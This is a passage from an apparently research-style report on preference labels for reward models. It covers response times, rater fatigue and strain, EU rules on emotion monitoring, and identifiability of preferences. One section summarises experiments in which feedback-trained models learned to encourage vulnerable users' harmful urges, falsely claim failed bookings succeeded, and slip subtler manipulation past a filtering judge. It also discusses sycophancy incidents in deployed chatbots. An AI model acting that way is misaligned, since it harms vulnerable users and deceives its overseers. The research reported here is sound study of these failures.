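$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

As its input grows from 0, tanh rises from 0 towards 1. When the answers have equal scores, the average time is $a^2$. With a threshold of one half, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

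Now count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1. Combining the two formulas gives

$$\frac{d}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

so someone who nearly always chooses A, and does so quickly, has a strong preference for it. The table shows what the model predicts with a threshold of 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
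|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 0.20 |

Raters choose almost the same way whether the difference between two options is 3 or 5, but their decision time is 40% shorter at 5. The formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that, at a difference of 3, one label with its response time is as informative as about 34 labels without response times. At a difference of 0.2, the response time adds only about 3% more information. Response time therefore helps least with close comparisons, where Wu found that mistakes did the most damage.

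### Results with simulated and real response times

Sawarni and colleagues estimated scores more accurately with response times than with choices alone, including on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images. But they simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so their results show how much developers could gain if people behaved exactly as that model predicts.

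*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses real response times from a task in which the experimenters controlled how different the two options were. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried almost none. Identifying which of the four possible sizes was used could take up to 2 bits, so a single response time reveals very little. The task also tested perception rather than preference, and every unequal pair had a correct answer.

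*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster choices reflect stronger preferences, and it trains the reward model to put the score gaps in that order. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary training using only 61–83% of the data, but the best test on real preference labels was disappointing.

In the MultiPref dataset, raters' response times were not a useful sign of how strongly they preferred one answer. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because raters also had to give reasons and judge each answer's truthfulness and harmlessness, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Agreement among the four raters of each comparison was a better sign, and using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard reward-model test, by 3 percentage points.

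*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although doing so would take little effort. The paper uses response times to estimate the average preference of a varied group without knowing who gave which label. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use them to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few of their choices. Neither method is designed to detect whether someone is tired.

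### A fast label can be careful or careless

The threshold $a$ is how much evidence a person needs before choosing. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that someone with a lower threshold decides faster but less consistently. A quick label can therefore come from a strong preference or from a low threshold.

Fatigue could also make people slower. Suppose a rested rater has a threshold of 1 and the better answer scores 1 point higher. They choose it 88% of the time, with an average decision time of 0.76. If fatigue halves their threshold, they choose it only 73% of the time and their average decision time drops to 0.23. If fatigue instead halves the rate at which they take in evidence, they again choose it 73% of the time, but their average decision time rises to 0.92. An auditor who looked only for fast labels would miss the second case.

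Raters can also speed up for harmless reasons. In the Setswana study, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, probably in part because the students had practised. The largest increase in speed came while agreement was still high, and the students had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

Reading time also makes decision time harder to measure for chatbot answers. At about 240 words a minute, an extra 100 words adds 25 seconds, which could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Long pauses are ambiguous too, since the rater may be checking a fact or taking a break.

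A third cause is AI use. Cox reported that reviewers of OpenAI's contractors treat unusually fast work as one sign that someone has used a chatbot. But a contractor who knows this can wait before submitting.

A developer should compare each rater's behavior with that rater's own usual behavior, because thirty seconds on a comparison may be normal for one person and half the usual time for another. A useful baseline would cover similar comparisons and adjust for text length and for raters getting faster with practice. The developer would still need a measure of quality, such as repeated comparisons or questions with known answers, to tell whether faster work was also worse.

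Studies that model response times may exclude the people a developer most wants to find. *Beyond Labels* (2026) timed people as they selected and ranked words. It excluded anyone who got even one known-answer question wrong, so its model describes attentive people.

A record of what a rater read could resolve some of the ambiguity. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs preference labels with estimates of which words the rater looked at and how they moved between the prompt and the answers. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the rater focused on a strange remark about using mayonnaise as a weapon, which appeared in the answer they later chose. Such a record could show that a rater never reached the second paragraph, but not whether they took in the words they looked at.

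### Asking raters and measuring their bodies

The easiest way to learn whether raters are tired is to ask them a short question at the start of a session and after each break. Their answers would record how they feel, which timestamps can't. But raters who fear losing work have a reason to say they are fine, and those paid for rest breaks might exaggerate their fatigue. Some raters also don't notice that they have become less careful.

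Asking raters about their mood can change their ratings. A rater who has just reported a bad mood may correct for it, as Schwarz and Clore's respondents seemed to do after the interviewer mentioned the weather. That would improve the data but make the effect of mood harder to measure.

Physiological measures of stress don't depend on what raters are willing to admit. Heart rate and skin conductance rise with arousal, and saliva samples show levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. But coffee or climbing stairs can also raise heart rate, and excitement can produce similar readings to anxiety. Cortisol varies with the time of day and typically peaks well after the stressful event, so it can't identify which label was affected. Even a perfect measure of arousal wouldn't show whether the rater's choices had changed.

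### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A system that could detect which raters were tired could send difficult comparisons to someone else. In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested this idea with simulated annotators and ordinary classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Each annotator had a typical accuracy, a mood from 1 to 10 that varied over the day, and a fatigue level that depended on how much work they had recently done.

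In the simulation, each point of mood above or below a person's average changed their accuracy by 6%. Fatigue began after 50 annotations and rose one level with every 20 more. Each level reduced accuracy by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another, so an annotator who had recently labelled 150 items would lose 12% or 24% accuracy. Mortágua based the mood effect loosely on studies of happiness and productivity, but had no data on annotation to use for the fatigue effects because none were available.

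Choosing annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue led to fewer errors than choosing by past accuracy alone, and the trained models also improved, though by less. The set-up nearly guaranteed this result, because the system had everyone's mood and workload and used the same rules that determined their errors. Part of the benefit probably came from sharing out the work, since choosing by past accuracy alone can keep sending items to the same few people. A manager could get that part of the benefit by limiting everyone's workload, without asking about anyone's mood.

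### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the most specific proposal about how strain might affect preference labels. In their model, raters' scores depend on their state, so the reward model learns from a mixture of preferences weighted by how often each state occurs in the data. Strain shifts this mixture lastingly only if it is common and tends to move scores in the same direction.

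Distress could affect raters' labels in two ways. Raters may bring it from other work, for example if a vendor moves them between labelling violent material and comparing chatbot answers, or the comparisons themselves may cause it when prompts describe abuse, self-harm or a crisis. An auditor would check whether labels change after upsetting assignments, perhaps with a delay, and whether they change within a session as upsetting prompts accumulate. Public sources don't reveal how many preference raters also label harmful material, so nobody outside the companies knows how often raters bring distress from that work.

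Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's central hypothesis is that strained raters reward answers that immediately acknowledge the user's feelings, offer unconditional validation, mirror those feelings, and discuss them at length before suggesting what to do. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity". They base the hypothesis on feelings-as-information theory and on attachment theory, according to which distressed people seek closeness and safety.

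Both theories make the hypothesis plausible, but neither shows that raters behave this way. A distressed person could just as easily find an effusive answer irritating, or stop caring about tone and pick the shorter answer.

### Five predictions, and which of them outsiders can test

| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Company records of each person's labels and exposure |
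| The style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Answers from any public model |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models with known differences in their raters' conditions |
| On distressing prompts, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice | The same |
| On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, affected models offer support more often | The same |

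Only the first prediction concerns raters directly. The others concern what a model would write if it had learned strained raters' preferences, but many other things could produce the same style. For example, a company may want its chatbot to sound warm, or a system prompt may call for a warm tone.

The second prediction is especially weak evidence, because a model trained entirely on rested raters' choices could show the same pattern. Rested raters would presumably also want more comfort in an answer about a bereavement than in one about tax. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare the prediction with a rival account in which training makes a model equally warmer on every subject.

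The proposed audit uses 200 prompts: 50 about trauma, 50 about loneliness, 50 neutral and 50 on the border between support and refusal. A program classifies each sentence of a model's answers and calculates measures such as

$$\frac{\text{number of validating sentences} + 1}{\text{number of redirecting sentences} + 1}$$

where a redirecting sentence suggests a coping strategy, a resource or a solution. An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, and one with two and three scores 0.75. Other measures include how early the first validation comes and how closely the answer's emotional vocabulary matches the user's.

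For a pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to collect 3,000 answers from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B: one trained on example answers, one after DPO, and one after further training with checkable rewards. The model is public, so the pilot needs no company data. However, GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in the DPO stage, so any change from that stage might come from an AI judge rather than from human raters. The pilot can test whether the measures are reliable and distinguish between models, but not whether strain affected anyone's labels.

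The paper's 30 September 2026 version contains a hypothesis and a plan but no pilot results. Outsiders could also examine real labels for drift. MultiPref identifies its raters and includes their response times, so it would be a reasonable place to start if the order of each person's labels can be recovered.

### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, and comparing raters with and without clinical training in managing emotions. For the first comparison, 100 people could rate answers on two days. Before rating, they would do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic on one day, as in Parslow and Rose's experiment, and a calm task of the same length on the other. Half would have the stressful day first, so that practice didn't favour either condition.

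Each day would include 40 emotional prompts, each with two equally accurate answers, one that dwells on the user's feelings and one that moves sooner to practical help. Other comparisons would have neutral prompts or a factual mistake in one of the answers. The researchers would show some comparisons on both days and randomise the order and the side on which each answer appeared.

If stress only makes people less consistent, their repeated choices should agree less often on every subject. If it makes them skim, they should miss more factual mistakes. The hypothesis predicts a narrower shift towards validating answers on emotional prompts. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 independent labels in each condition. The design provides 4,000, which leaves some room for labels from the same person not being independent.

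To study the effects of months of upsetting work, researchers could work with a vendor to make a harmless change for randomly chosen teams, such as giving them longer breaks or spreading distressing prompts more evenly over their week. Any resulting difference in the labels would be good evidence that working conditions affect preferences. Even the laboratory study would need an ethics review, since some participants may have lived through what the prompts describe.

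### Monitoring workers' emotions

In the European Union, a company generally can't use AI to watch its raters for signs of stress, because Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

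The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm, but not from the content of what someone writes. They also interpret the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, and the medical exception doesn't permit general monitoring for stress or burnout, so monitoring raters to improve training data would clearly not qualify under either exception.

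The Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, and give the example of systems that detect tired drivers and pilots. A tool that detected only fatigue could therefore fall outside the ban, although data protection law would still apply. The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they assign tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or monitor their performance. It is less clear whether the time someone takes to choose an answer counts as biometric data.

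A second EU law, the Platform Work Directive, may matter more for raters who find work through online platforms. It forbids these platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A platform that automatically assigned comparisons based on raters' reported moods could break this rule even if the raters had volunteered the information.

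These laws offer little protection to many raters. A vendor that monitored raters in Kenya for an American client would probably fall outside both laws, unless someone used the results in the EU.

Monitoring raters for strain would produce many false accusations, even where it is legal. Suppose raters are under strain for 10% of their working hours, and a detector catches 80% of those hours but also flags 20% of normal ones. Of every 100 hours, it would flag 8 strained and 18 normal, so about 70% of its warnings would be wrong. If raters can lose pay or future work because of a warning, they will also learn to hide signs of strain, and those who most need breaks will have a reason to skip them.

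A developer can avoid much of this by recording working conditions, such as hours worked, breaks taken and the number of distressing prompts, instead of emotions. It can set limits on these for all raters without diagnosing any of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure may improve the labels as well as the raters' lives.

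## What happens when the preferences come from users in distress?

Training a chatbot on users' ratings can teach it to encourage vulnerable people in harmful behaviour, because those people rate it highly for doing so. In simulations, models learned to do this to users who made up only 2% of the population while treating everyone else well. Evidence from real users is weaker but consistent with this.

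A developer can at least record a paid rater's hours, breaks and assignments, but usually knows much less about the conditions in which an ordinary user taps a thumbs-up.

### How a thumbs-up differs from a paid rating

A paid rater may have to pass a test and follow written instructions, but anyone with an account can rate a chatbot's answer, including someone who is drunk, grieving or in a manic episode. Most people never do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The few who react can therefore have far more influence than their share of users. If distressed users received 1% of all messages but reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 9% of the reactions.

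The user also has a personal stake in the answer. Someone getting divorced may prefer the reply that blames their spouse, while a paid rater comparing the same replies can consider which gives better advice.

The conversation can also change the user before they rate it. Someone who has spent an hour hearing that their colleagues are plotting against them may give a thumbs-up because they now believe it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can reward only tactics that work on raters in general. But users reveal their worries and beliefs as they talk, so training can reward different tactics for different people.

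### What Meta's model learned from hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a Love reaction. They then trained versions of Llama 3 on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and Love, with a different weight for Love in each, and tested them on real users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
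|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model became more cheerful. It also began to end conversations early, because users often give a heart as they say goodbye. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The original reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the reply with the higher Love score left out that question and offered a list of resources.

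Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But people who have become dependent on a chatbot also keep coming back, so returning doesn't show that the replies helped them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

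The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

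Testing each change separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 point and the thumbs reward raises it by 2. If the thumbs reward has a quarter of the total weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.25 points. If another change also reduces the main reward's penalty from 1 point to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.05 points, though neither change alone would have been enough.

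OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

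OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to testers' impressions, consider an optional trial phase for interested users, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. None of these promises concerned which users' ratings should count. In its first explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not suggest in either account that distressed users in particular caused the shift.

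### Training on single ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what could happen if a developer relied on such ratings more heavily. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which learns from single ratings instead of comparisons. For each rated answer it calculates

$$h = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z\right]$$

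The logarithm is the same as in DPO, and $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved overall from the starting model. Apart from optional weights, the loss is $1 - \sigma(h)$ for a thumbs-up and $1 - \sigma(-h)$ for a thumbs-down, so training makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely.

Surprising labels affect training less under KTO than under DPO. The size of a KTO update is proportional to $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is 0.25 when $h$ is 0 and only 0.10 when $h$ is 2 or −2. This may limit the harm from accidental ratings, but it doesn't protect against a group of users who consistently reward the same kind of answer.

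In each round of training, Williams and colleagues had the model talk to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. After training on these examples with KTO, the updated model talked to new users. The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and covered four settings.

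| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a strong urge, such as to gamble, take drugs or steal | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it |
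| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and told her how to keep her colleagues from noticing. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

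### How the models learned to target 2% of users

In those first experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. This is especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. The vulnerable users, whose backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The others were described as independent and rewarded good advice.

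Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. The good ratings from the other 98% didn't prevent this. The score $r(x,y)$ in the formula for the ideal policy depends on the prompt $x$, which here includes the user's background, so a model that can tell the groups apart can maximise its reward by treating them differently. Careful raters can offset careless ones only when the model must give both groups the same answer.

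The training process doesn't flag any of this. The reward goes up and most conversations are fine. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model misbehaved with all of them and nobody else, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original on three standard tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language.

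The model also learned to target vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. In further tests, half the users were vulnerable. In one test, the users' backgrounds differed only in that the vulnerable ones liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the backgrounds described their character. In another test, both groups started with identical descriptions, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. The model learns whichever clue predicts that a harmful answer will earn a good rating. With real users, signs of distress could be such a clue.

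Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit. A reviewer who read it might catch some cases but mistake others for kindness.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to each round. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem had got better.

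GPT-4o-mini then acted as a judge, removing harmful conversations before training. Different versions used a simple instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, or the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge missed much of this subtler behaviour.

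In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that were left.

### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so in practice. A language model played the users, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting anyone who took the harmful action had a good experience. Real distress is also harder to recognise than a background note describing a user as gullible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that a study with real users would be costly and might be unethical. They point to an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at misleading real human raters about whether an answer was correct, though in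 less serious situations.

There doesn't appear to be a published replication of the 2% result. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses the related problem of measuring and detecting manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities.

The closest evidence from real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them. Disempowerment potential was more common when users showed signs of vulnerability.

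Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements and showed signs of regret. A thumbs-up therefore seems least useful when the user hasn't noticed the harm.

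Because this analysis compared kinds of conversation, it can't show whether distressed users rate differently from others, or how the same person would have rated a better answer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, vulnerability became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to reveal it, or that more vulnerable people may have begun leaving feedback. A developer therefore can't assume that the mix of people leaving ratings stays the same.

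The bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not carry through to training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for them nor corrected the problem.

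Sycophancy also appears to be concentrated in personal conversations. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures quoted in 2026 by the programmer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. The categories overlap.

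| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* estimates the first two groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations during a week in December 2025. They used a broader definition and counted conversations rather than people, so the figures don't show that Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

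These groups are much smaller than the 2% in the simulations. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the vulnerable group shrank, but they didn't report results for groups this small. Ordinary stress, loneliness and grief are also far more common than the emergencies in OpenAI's table.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, suggest professional help and avoid affirming delusions. It also sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. This information dates from October 2025, when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model, and may be out of date.

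More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. In their reviews, the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements, so even experts often disagree about how a chatbot should answer someone in crisis.

OpenAI acknowledges that detecting rare emergencies produces false alarms. If 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand would find 90 real cases and flag about 1,000 other messages. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

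### Do ratings from these conversations count?

No provider appears to have said publicly that it excludes or gives less weight to ratings from users in distress. In its October 2025 account of how ChatGPT should respond to these users, OpenAI doesn't mention what happens to their ratings. Providers may filter this feedback without saying so.

Meta's paper comes closest to an answer. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely gave hearts to appropriate refusals, so they used a safety classifier to remove examples that taught the reward model to penalise such refusals. This helped only slightly, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on Love. The filter screened for unsafe feedback rather than distressed users, so the experiment doesn't show whether excluding those users' ratings would work.

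Excluding users in distress would remove little data, since the detector in the example above would flag only about 0.1% of messages. A false alarm would mean one lost rating, whereas for a paid rater it might mean lost pay. But the filter would discard a suicidal user's thumbs-down on a cold or dangerous reply, which is the kind of feedback a developer needs. It would also miss anyone whose distress didn't show.

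### Contractors who read real conversations

Another option is to have someone other than the user judge the conversation. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides.

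IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives more detail of Cox's findings. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then criticise several possible replies and score each from 1 to 7. They also see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user. One contractor said the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. This could produce systematic errors even if every contractor follows the guidelines carefully.

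A contractor has less reason than the user to reward flattery, and the chatbot hasn't spent weeks gaining the contractor's trust. Training on contractors' scores also rewards the model for exploiting a user's weaknesses only if the contractor likes the result. But contractors may miss subtle manipulation, as the judge did in the booking experiment. They also can't see what happened to the user afterwards, and reading about other people's crises may put them under strain too.

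This kind of review also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove names, addresses and other identifying details, but Cox reports that the company admits some sensitive information gets through. In several of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. According to IBTimes Australia, ordinary ChatGPT accounts allow this use of conversations by default, and people who opt out can't withdraw earlier conversations. Anthropic told Cox that it reviews conversations only from users who have opted in.

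## Which errors cannot be found from the preferences alone?

When most raters make the same mistake, their labels can look exactly like those of raters who are right. No statistical method can distinguish the two cases without an assumption about the raters or information from outside the labels. This kind of error could come from strain across a whole workforce or from instructions that nearly everyone misunderstands in the same way. Outside information can expose many shared errors, but every source of it also introduces errors of its own.

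### Two raters against one

Suppose Maya, Tom and Ines label the same 100 comparisons. Maya and Tom always agree, and Ines always picks the other answer. Maya and Tom may be right every time, or Ines may be right every time while Maya and Tom share one mistake, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident. Both explanations fit all 300 labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer either, and adding more comparisons with the same pattern wouldn't help.

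Statisticians say that a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it. The raters' accuracy isn't identifiable here.

Methods such as Dawid-Skene resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most raters do better than chance. The average accuracy is two thirds if Maya and Tom are right and one third if Ines is, so the assumption favours Maya and Tom. The assumption is sensible for most tasks, but the labels can't confirm it.

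Raters can also be accurate overall but usually wrong on the comparisons that matter most. Suppose they choose the better answer 90% of the time on ordinary comparisons, but only 20% of the time on the one comparison in ten where the worse answer flatters the user. Their overall accuracy is 83%, which seems high, but a developer who trusted the majority would still get most of the flattery comparisons wrong.

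Once a developer allows for shared mistakes, far more explanations are possible. Maya and Tom might be right on 70 comparisons and wrong together on the other 30. This is very unlikely under Dawid-Skene, because two people working independently would rarely make the same 30 mistakes. But it is quite plausible if both skip the second paragraph of every answer.

### What a person wants and how they err

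The same difficulty arises with a single person. Suppose a rater chooses comforting answers over practical ones 60% of the time. Let $u$ be how much more they value the comforting answer, and let $b$ be how far their judgement errs towards it:

$$P(\text{comforting answer chosen}) = \sigma(u + b)$$

If a rater chooses the comforting answer 60% of the time, $u + b$ is about 0.4, where $u$ is the rater's actual preference for that answer and $b$ is a consistent error in judging it. The rater may want comfort ($u = 0.4$, $b = 0$), or may want practical help and misjudge which answer provides it ($u = -0.4$, $b = 0.8$). The labels determine only the sum. The Bradley-Terry model in effect sets $b$ to zero, so it treats any consistent error as part of the rater's preference.

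Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with this behaviour, because the planner could ignore $R$ and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

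Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and give three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves as they do by fixed rule.
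- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible explanation to be longer.

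Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't reliably distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. A rater who values accuracy and chooses according to that value makes the same choices as one who values inaccuracy and chooses against that value. The two descriptions differ by a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language they are written in.

### Replies to the argument

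The weakest step is the claim that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture with supporting arguments. Critics reply that people's wants and biases produce their behaviour, so even a complicated description of those wants and biases may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour.

Critics also say the argument proves too much. A physicist could explain every event by an empty universe and a law listing everything that happens in it, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Defenders answer that physicists mainly need to predict events, whereas a system that predicted a person perfectly would still have to decide which of their choices to respect and which to treat as mistakes. The critics have a good case against the three absurd explanations but a weaker one against the reversed explanation, because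 a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that a system has to start with some of them because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

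*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions: that people choose nearly as well as they could, or that the observer knows what they want on some tasks. The researchers simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, then trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned. Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the loss from the network's own inaccuracy was larger than this gain.

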